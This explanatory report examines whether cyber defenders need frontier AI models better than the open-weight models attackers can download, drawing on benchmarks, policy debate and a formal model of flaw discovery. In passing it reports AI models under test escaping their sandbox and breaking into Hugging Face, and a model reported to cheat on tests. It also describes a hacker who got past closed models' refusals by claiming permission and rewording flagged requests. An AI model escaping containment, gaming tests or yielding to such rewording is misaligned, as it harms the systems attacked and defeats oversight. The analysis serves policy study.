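# Do defenders need frontier AI against attackers who use open-weight models?

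## What is the argument that holding back frontier AI would disarm defenders?

Anyone, including criminals and hostile states, can download capable AI models for free. Some security practitioners and policy analysts conclude that defenders need better models than attackers have, and that limits on building or releasing stronger models would weaken defenders without affecting attackers. The dispute over this argument is mostly about cybersecurity, but it also covers defence against biological attacks and detecting when people use AI for hacking, fraud or weapons.

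### The terms

An AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests, so it can monitor those requests, block some of them and ban users who abuse the service. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall it.

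*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what developers permanently give up when they publish a model's weights: monitoring, control over who uses the model, the ability to improve its safeguards later, and the option of withdrawing it. Users can often train away a model's refusals with little effort. AISI also lists advantages of open weights. An organisation can run such a model privately, adapt it to its own work and pay only for the computing, and no provider can change or retire it.

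A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. In 2026 these are closed models, which the public can use only through their developers' services. The *open-weight lag* is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. AISI estimated it at four to seven months for hacking skills.

An *exploit* is a working method of using a software flaw to make a system do something its owner does not want. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. An *N-day* is a flaw that has been disclosed or fixed but remains open on systems whose owners have not updated them. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and reaching users. Models doing security work usually run inside a *harness*, software that gives them tools, divides up their tasks and checks their results.

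The *offense-defense balance* describes how much a defender must spend, or be able to do, to offset a given effort by an attacker. The *required lead* is narrower. It is how much more capable the defender's model must be than the attacker's for a given defence to hold. A bank might have to spend ten times what its attackers spend and still not need a better model than theirs, because it can make up the difference with staff and computers. Attackers and defenders are at *parity* when their models are equally capable. If parity is enough for the defence to hold, the required lead is zero.

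### The argument in steps

*Frontier restraint* means any deliberate limit on training or releasing models more capable than today's best, whether one company adopts it, one state imposes it or several agree on it.

1. Attackers already have capable models, and nobody can take those models back.
2. Defence holds only while defenders have better models than attackers do.
3. Frontier models give defenders that lead, and restraint would end it.
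4. Nothing else, such as quicker patching or more staff, could take the place of the lead.
5. Restraint therefore costs society some of its defence, and anyone who proposes restraint must count that cost.

The conclusion is only that holding back frontier AI has a drawback. Someone who accepts every step of the argument could still favour restraint because the danger of losing control of more powerful systems seems greater.

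Few people state the whole argument, but Saxe (2026) comes closest in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that attackers can take open-weight models only months behind the closed ones, remove the safety training and train them further for attack. Attackers are unlikely, he says, to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them. Making the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring, would therefore help defenders most and put them ahead, giving them "an unfair advantage". Yet the work Saxe prioritizes consists mostly of routine fixes for administrators' login pages open to the internet, missing multi-factor authentication, software with known holes and accounts with too many privileges. He wants AI to speed this work up, but much of it does not obviously require a frontier model, which weakens the claim that nothing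 could replace one.

Others defend only parts of the argument. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told the panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) that America's adversaries will have the technology "in months" whatever the country does. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), holds that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders "at a relative disadvantage".

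Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry open letter of 24 July with signatories including Microsoft, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, argues that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need "comparable capabilities". Parity with attackers would meet that need, so the letter gives a reason to keep open-weight models legal but does not by itself show that defence depends on the next frontier model.

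### Three kinds of restraint

A government or company can hold back frontier AI by stopping the training of stronger models, delaying or limiting their release, or making released models refuse certain uses. Defenders lose something different in each case, but much of the writing on this subject treats these measures as one.

Under a limit on training, nobody, including the developers, gets a stronger model, and defenders keep everything they already use. The limit does not have to stop training completely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* focuses mainly on restricting the inputs to development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace of improvement in September 2026, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that pacing "does not mean halting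 model training".

Release limits instead restrict who may use a stronger model that already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its model with the greatest hacking ability, to a small group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing. In June an executive order by President Trump required a 30-day government review before companies could share new models even with trusted partners, according to Broadband Breakfast's report of the panel. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

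R Street, a free-market think tank, argued in June that tiered access does not keep capable models from attackers but does stop defenders who weren't selected from scanning their own code. The selected defenders, however, get a model that attackers lack, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) defends limited release for this reason. The paper uses the term *differential access* for giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than attackers can get. Ee and Kraprayoon want defenders to use the extra time to find and fix flaws before the same capability spreads, and they warn that most of that time will be wasted unless hospitals, utilities and ports get help. Whether limited release disarms defenders or gives them a lead therefore depends on how many of them get access and what they do with the extra months.

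The remaining kind, refusals, affects people who already have access. The best-known case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ondrejka (2026) describes the response in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. The investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of attack commands and exploit code. The commercial models they tried blocked the work because their safety systems could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI planning software to military commands, and he declares this commercial interest.

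The episode supports a narrower conclusion than the general warning against restrictions that Williamson draws from it. The frontier models existed and Hugging Face could access them, so neither a limit on training nor a delay in release caused the trouble. The responders instead used a model that anybody could download, and it was probably weaker than the models that had carried out the attack. They therefore do not seem to have needed a better model than the attackers had, or even an equally good one, to reconstruct the break-in afterwards. The incident gives no evidence about whether a better model could have kept the intruders out.

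### What defenders can download too

The argument overlooks that defenders can download any open-weight model on the same day attackers can. If every frontier developer stopped training tomorrow, defenders with access to closed models would start with a lead of some months. That lead would shrink if the developers of open-weight models kept improving them, and it would eventually disappear when open models matched the best closed ones. But the pause alone would not put defenders behind, because both sides would get each later open model at the same time. The same is true of delaying the release of new closed models.

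Having better models than attackers helps defenders. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight systems as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed systems can act before others get the same capabilities without safeguards. A software company that searches its code with a stronger model than any attacker has can remove flaws that no attacker has yet been able to find. How much protection defenders would lose without this lead depends on how large a lead they need. If models as good as the attackers' are enough, the claim that defenders need better ones is false, and holding back frontier AI would weaken defence only a little. If defenders do need better models, the argument still depends on its remaining steps. The lead they need may well differ between hacking, biology and the detection of misuse, and between tasks within hacking.

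Equal access to weights does not always make the two sides equal, though. There are three main exceptions.

*Attackers can have private versions.* A criminal group that trains an open-weight model further on its own collection of exploits has a model that no defender can download. A state can train its own model in secret. Defenders can also adapt open models, and a company knows its own systems better than an intruder does. These strengths may reduce the attackers' advantage, but they may not eliminate it.

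*The two sides may have unequal computing power.* The same model gets further when its user can afford to run it longer. In AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network, one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Saxe counts computing power as an advantage for defenders, who have far more of it in total. But that doesn't help a rural water utility that has no budget for AI and nobody to run it, and attackers can choose to target such a utility.

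Restrictions can hinder defenders, who follow them, more than attackers, who don't. Ondrejka points out that attackers use stolen accounts and leaked models while defenders go through procurement and audit. Refusals can also hinder defenders more than attackers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. They flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and continued. Hugging Face's investigators did have permission, but refusals kept them from getting their work done.

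Only rules of this last sort can put defenders below parity through policy alone. The clearest example would be a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, which some US officials were reportedly considering in July 2026. It would deprive law-abiding defenders of models that attackers would continue to use. Amodei opposed such a ban in a statement published by Anthropic, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The ban would also restrict models behind the frontier without limiting the training of stronger ones, so it would not be a form of frontier restraint.

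### The positions, and why 2026

The question became practical in the spring and summer. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed since it began testing in 2023. In July, a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release set off the industry's campaign for open weights. By August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* was warning of "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more common. In the same months, people were calling for both slower frontier development and better defences.

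Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer of the security company Aisle, opposes limiting access to capable models but acknowledges the case for it. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), she said on 22 June that elite state hackers already have the skills, but a capable model puts years of expertise within reach of many more people, and limits can slow that spread. She argued, however, that finding a flaw to fix it takes the same capability as finding one to exploit it, and that export controls on encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders.

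Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, accepts much of the other side's argument about defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause and counts AI systems among "our best tools for defending" against AI that others misuse. He disagrees about who gains from wide access. In his July statement, he thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. He gave the example of biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even if all went well.

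Uren argued in June that ordinary hacking no longer takes a frontier model and that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should put their effort into tightening security everywhere. He accepts the argument's starting point about attackers but proposes a remedy other than a better model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found in August that most of the groups most worried about AI catastrophe had stayed quietly neutral on open weights.

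In October a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", cast some doubt on these views. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had written a few weeks earlier that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched Mythos in hacking ability and that little public harm had followed. On 30 October he largely stood by that but admitted he was nervous about it.

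## How capable are the open-weight models that attackers can use?

Attackers can download models that do much of a hacker's work, so the first step of the argument holds. Most estimates for 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. That lag is the largest lead defenders can get by using the best closed models.

Testers usually estimate an open-weight model's lag by giving it and several older closed models the same tasks. They find the closed model with the most similar score and count the months between the two releases. The estimate depends a good deal on which tasks they choose.

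### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI used two kinds of test for its July analysis. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than that. Each model had five attempts at a task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.)

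GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking even when it was new.

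AISI gives the simulated attack less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks to test on. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or because it cannot carry out a long plan. The two tests gave AISI its range of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

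The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged the model's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, but its overall ability to be closer to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

All the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in capability in April. AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump. The next leading open model, Kimi K3 from Beijing's Moonshot AI, had not made that jump by July.

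*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Crashing the program is an early stage, and the final stage is being able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it for 20 on average.

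In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

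Both institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare raw ability. A criminal with an ordinary account gets a closed model with its safeguards on, but can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and use its full ability. The practical gap for attackers is therefore smaller than the measured one.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and at first let only selected security partners use it. Z.ai's description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. It says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, although Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting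 it practise in controlled environments.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

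Anthropic's test followed on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. Kumari also reports that on one of Anthropic's own benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not managed any of them.

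Anthropic also had human researchers work with the model. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Benchmarks in which a model works alone do not measure how much it can help a skilled person in this way.

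Lambert's statement that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos is fair on this comparison, but it matched Mythos Preview, the April version, and Anthropic had since released Mythos 5. In the joint test in July, the best American models completed exploits for about half of the 41 flaws, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of its attempts in Anthropic's test. The two tests differ in their set-up and in how they count results, so the gap between these figures is not an exact measure of progress. It does suggest that frontier models had already improved by the time an open model matched Mythos Preview.

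### Why the lag depends on the test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate abilities, and an attack needs both. Breaking into a company usually also takes the ability to move from machine to machine for hours or days, recover from failures and keep track of what has worked. Open-weight models seem closest to the frontier at finding flaws and furthest from it in long attacks.

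GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Axios reported that this was better than Anthropic's Fable 5. In its blog post *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company noze cautions that CyberGym doesn't measure the ability to find vulnerabilities. It also cites the benchmark's own paper, in which manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed nine zero-days. A high score on known flaws is therefore a poor guide to how many new ones a model would find.

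The results are very different for long attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several stages that depend on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the 13 at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. Leading closed models completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, but the sets of scenarios were not identical. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. The lag on long attacks may therefore be longer than CAISI's figure of four months.

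A small difference in reliability on short tasks can become a large one over a whole attack, which helps explain why long attacks separate the models so clearly. If all 32 steps of the simulated network attack were equally hard, a model that completed each step 93% of the time would finish about one run in ten, while one that completed each step 99% of the time would finish about seven in ten. Those rates are close to the results of Kimi K3 and the best closed model, respectively. In reality, some steps are much harder than others, and GLM-5.2 seems to have got stuck at one point instead of failing at random.

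Epoch AI's index of hacking ability combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 is about as capable as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research instead rated 291 tasks by how long they take a person. It found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can handle has taken about that long to double, so on Lyptus's figures an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

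| Tester | Open-weight model | Tasks | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's hacking tests | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | about 15 benchmarks, mostly exploit building | 6 to 7 months |
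| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | open models in general | 291 tasks rated by human working time | 5.7 months |

Testers disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other areas. Epoch AI puts the general lag since January 2026 at four months on average, which is shorter than its figure for hacking. CAISI, by contrast, found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an overall lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro that is longer than the five months AISI found on short hacking tasks. The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the disagreement. Epoch AI's hacking index focuses more on exploit building, and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on that index. A jump of that size lengthens the measured lag until an open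 model matches it.

### What an attack costs

Open models are much cheaper to run. AISI's costs per run for the long network attack overstate the saving somewhat, because DeepSeek V4-Pro, by far the cheapest model, did not get as far as the closed models. AISI compared pairs of closed and open models on short tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

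The testing company Vals found a similar difference in November. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that one attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers spent $20.40 using GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, to build an exploit from two Chrome flaws that were already public. This took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes.

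Low prices let an attacker make up for an unreliable model by running it many times. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten, ten runs will produce at least one success about 65% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a step that the model can never do. It also works better in a simulation than in a real company, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

The largest open models still need powerful hardware. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's size as 700 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. An attacker can rent suitable machines, but running the model privately takes more effort than opening an account with an AI service.

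In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks that many criminals would find the effort worthwhile. He thinks no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy. Criminals could gain more from an agent that helps with many ordinary tasks, and no provider monitors what they do on their own machines. One person could supervise several agents as they break into networks and spread through them. If Saxe is right, the models these criminals needed were available by June 2026, and a lag of a few months behind the frontier matters mainly for harder targets.

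### How far to trust the results

The simulated networks make break-ins look easier than they are. "The Last Ones" has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, and its designers built in a path for the attacker to find. A model that finishes it could still fail against a company that monitors its network. Since closed and open models face the same simplified network, the simplifications affect estimates of what models can do more than estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

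The tests may also understate what the models could do in an attacker's hands. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The token budget can also make a large difference. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Most published tests use one model at a time, but attackers can combine them. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested open models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker on its own than the older GLM 5.1, but it approached the problems differently, and the two together could do more than either could separately.

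Models sometimes recall an answer instead of working it out. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect what the tester changed. A real zero-day may have no clean original to recall, so memory would help less. But in some runs, the recalled code only supported a finding that the model had already made. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so these results don't necessarily mean that GLM-5.3's lag is longer than it looks.

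Some testers also have an interest in the result. Z.ai publishes scores for its own product. Anthropic sells closed models, and a warning about a rival's open model could help its business. But Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, which it had considered too dangerous for general release, and that makes its own product look less impressive. Its result also fits CAISI's, because Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, about the lag CAISI estimated.

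### The newest models

In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it said it had deliberately made worse at hacking. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the changes scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures when it announced the model. If they are right, the changes roughly doubled the model's failure rate at hacking, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still did better than its predecessor.

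The Vals test in November compared DeepSeek with a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved security users. OpenAI's model achieved about 81% of its goals and DeepSeek 73%. These are averages over two scenarios, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian report on the test. In one scenario, the model had to enter a company's network through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach another, and OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek 21. If both scenarios count equally in the averages, DeepSeek must have done slightly better than OpenAI's model in the simpler one. Two scenarios are too few to establish that the lag has shrunk, but the open model again fell behind on the longer attack.

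AISI has since built a harder test, a simulated company called Zero Energy with automated protection on its machines and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

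Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. Haigh added that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, because nobody was watching Zero Energy's network.

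## When must a defender's AI be better than the attacker's?

A defender needs a better model than the attacker's when the attacker's model can find flaws that the defender's model cannot find at all. If both models can find the same flaws, the defender can manage without a better model by searching more often and fixing each flaw before an attacker uses it. Most of the theory behind this answer predates the models now being debated. It treats flaws, effort and computing power abstractly, so it shows what the answer depends on but not how real software behaves.

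### What happens when both sides spend more

Scholars of war often express the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. They give the example of a border wall. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as one along half of it.

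Writers also use the term for other things, such as the extent of the damage and the difficulty of attacking. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists both uses and expresses doubt that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours overall. Whether it is enough for defenders to have a model as good as the attacker's is a narrower question, and it has a fairly clear answer for zero-days.

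In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, also at random. One unit of effort finds one flaw. The attacker gains a zero-day only by finding a flaw that the defender has missed, because the defender fixes the others. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

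A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the software has 100 flaws and both sides put the same effort into finding them. If each finds 10, the attacker has about nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

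Two small random searches rarely turn up the same flaw, so when both sides put in little effort, the defender's fixes remove few of the flaws the attacker has found. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has little left to find. The same formula gives the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day. The attacker needs two units of effort if the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, ten if the defender has found 90, and 100 if the defender has found 99. In this model, the attacker needs much less effort than the defender until the defender has found almost all the flaws.

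Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as attackers and defenders both putting in more effort. An open-weight model could therefore make software less safe for a while, even if both sides get it on the same day. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect of such tools is unclear, but they expect defenders to benefit in the long term if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones.

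Whether a defender's AI must be better than the attacker's depends on how many flaws there are. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that searching for flaws does defenders little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the best data they knew of supported him but didn't settle the matter. Their formula gives a similar result when the number of flaws is very large. If there are 10,000 flaws and each side finds 50, the attacker loses only a quarter of one flaw on average.

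Withers (2025) takes a similar view of real software in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He calls the number of flaws in sufficiently complex programs "effectively inexhaustible" given how people now write software. If so, defenders can never find them all. But they only need to find the flaws that an attacker's model could find and use. That number may well be finite even if the total is not, and it grows as attackers' models improve.

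The pattern also fails for some kinds of defence. It holds if fully protecting a weak point stops attacks there, and if a defender who spends enough can protect every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and get in each other's way when there are too many. If each interceptor hits half the time, then on average five missiles get through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and 50 get through when 100 face 100.

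This difference matters for AI because some digital defences are more like missile defence. Fixing a flaw stops every later attempt to exploit it, whereas an email filter has to catch each fraudulent message separately. A filter that stops 99% of fraudulent emails lets through 10 out of 1,000 and 1,000 out of 100,000. If AI lets attackers send a hundred times as many messages and defenders filter a hundred times as many, the defender is worse off unless the filter also becomes more accurate.

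### An example with 100 flaws

A variation on the zero-day model shows when extra searching can replace a better AI model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a "pass" is one complete run of an AI model over its code. Each pass has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, independently of other passes. The defender searches first and fixes every flaw it finds, and then the attacker searches for those that remain.

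A flaw survives one defender pass with a probability of 0.9, so it survives *d* passes with a probability of 0.9^*d*. An attacker who makes *a* passes finds a given surviving flaw with a probability of 1 − 0.9^*a*. The attacker's chance of finding at least one of the 100 is therefore:

1 − [1 − 0.9^*d* × (1 − 0.9^*a*)]^100

After 50 defender passes, about half a flaw remains on average, and an attacker who makes five passes has about a 19% chance of finding a flaw. After 100 defender passes, that chance is about 0.1%.

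Suppose there are also three flaws that only the attacker's model can find, and the attacker has five tries at each, with a 10% chance of success per try. At least one of the 15 tries will then succeed about 79% of the time. More passes by the defender cannot bring the risk below that figure.

| Defender's passes | Attacker's passes | Flaws only the attacker's model can find | Chance that the attacker finds a flaw |
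|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 19% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 40% |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 5 | 3 | 83% |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 79% |

In the first five rows, both sides have equally good models, and the attacker's chance of success ranges from near certainty to almost nothing, depending on how thoroughly the defender has searched. Once the defender has made 100 passes, the attacker gains very little by making 100 passes instead of five, because there is usually nothing left to find. The defender can use more computing power in place of a better model only for flaws that its model can find.

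The attacker's model may find three flaws that the defender's model misses just because it is different, even if it isn't better overall. Withers asks whether stronger AI systems find everything that weaker ones find, and notes that weaker human researchers sometimes spot what stronger ones overlook. If the same is true of models, even a defender with the best model could lose to an attacker with a weaker one. In Lebovic's simulated break-ins, two open models together did more than either did alone, which suggests that such differences exist.

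In that case, the defender can solve the problem by running the attacker's model as well, which anyone can do if its weights are public. Fifty passes will then almost certainly remove the three flaws. The defender remains unable to find them only if the attacker's model is private. A frontier model might also find them, but being more capable does not guarantee that it will.

### What the example leaves out

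The example may greatly overstate how well repeated searching works, because it treats all flaws as equally hard to find and every pass as independent. Real flaws differ in difficulty. Suppose each pass has a probability of 0.19 of finding each of 50 flaws, and 0.01 of finding each of the other 50. The average is still 0.1. But after 100 defender passes, an attacker with five passes succeeds about 60% of the time instead of 0.1%, because the easy flaws are soon gone and each later pass finds few of the hard ones. The defender would need about 550 passes to bring the risk down to 1%, compared with 79 when all flaws are equally hard to find.

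The assumption of independence has the opposite effect when both sides search only a little. If each makes five passes, the attacker will hold on average about 24 flaws that the defender missed when all flaws are equally hard to find, but only about 14 when half are easy. The number falls because both sides tend to find the easy flaws, and the defender fixes them. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that more overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender, and they thought automated tools' discoveries might overlap more than people's. Two copies of the same model with the same harness would probably find many of the same flaws, which is a reason to think parity helps defenders more than a calculation with independent searches suggests.

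The example also assumes that a fix protects every user as soon as the defender finds the flaw. This favours the defender, since real fixes take time to write and install, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. The example also favours the defender by letting it finish all its passes before the attacker starts.

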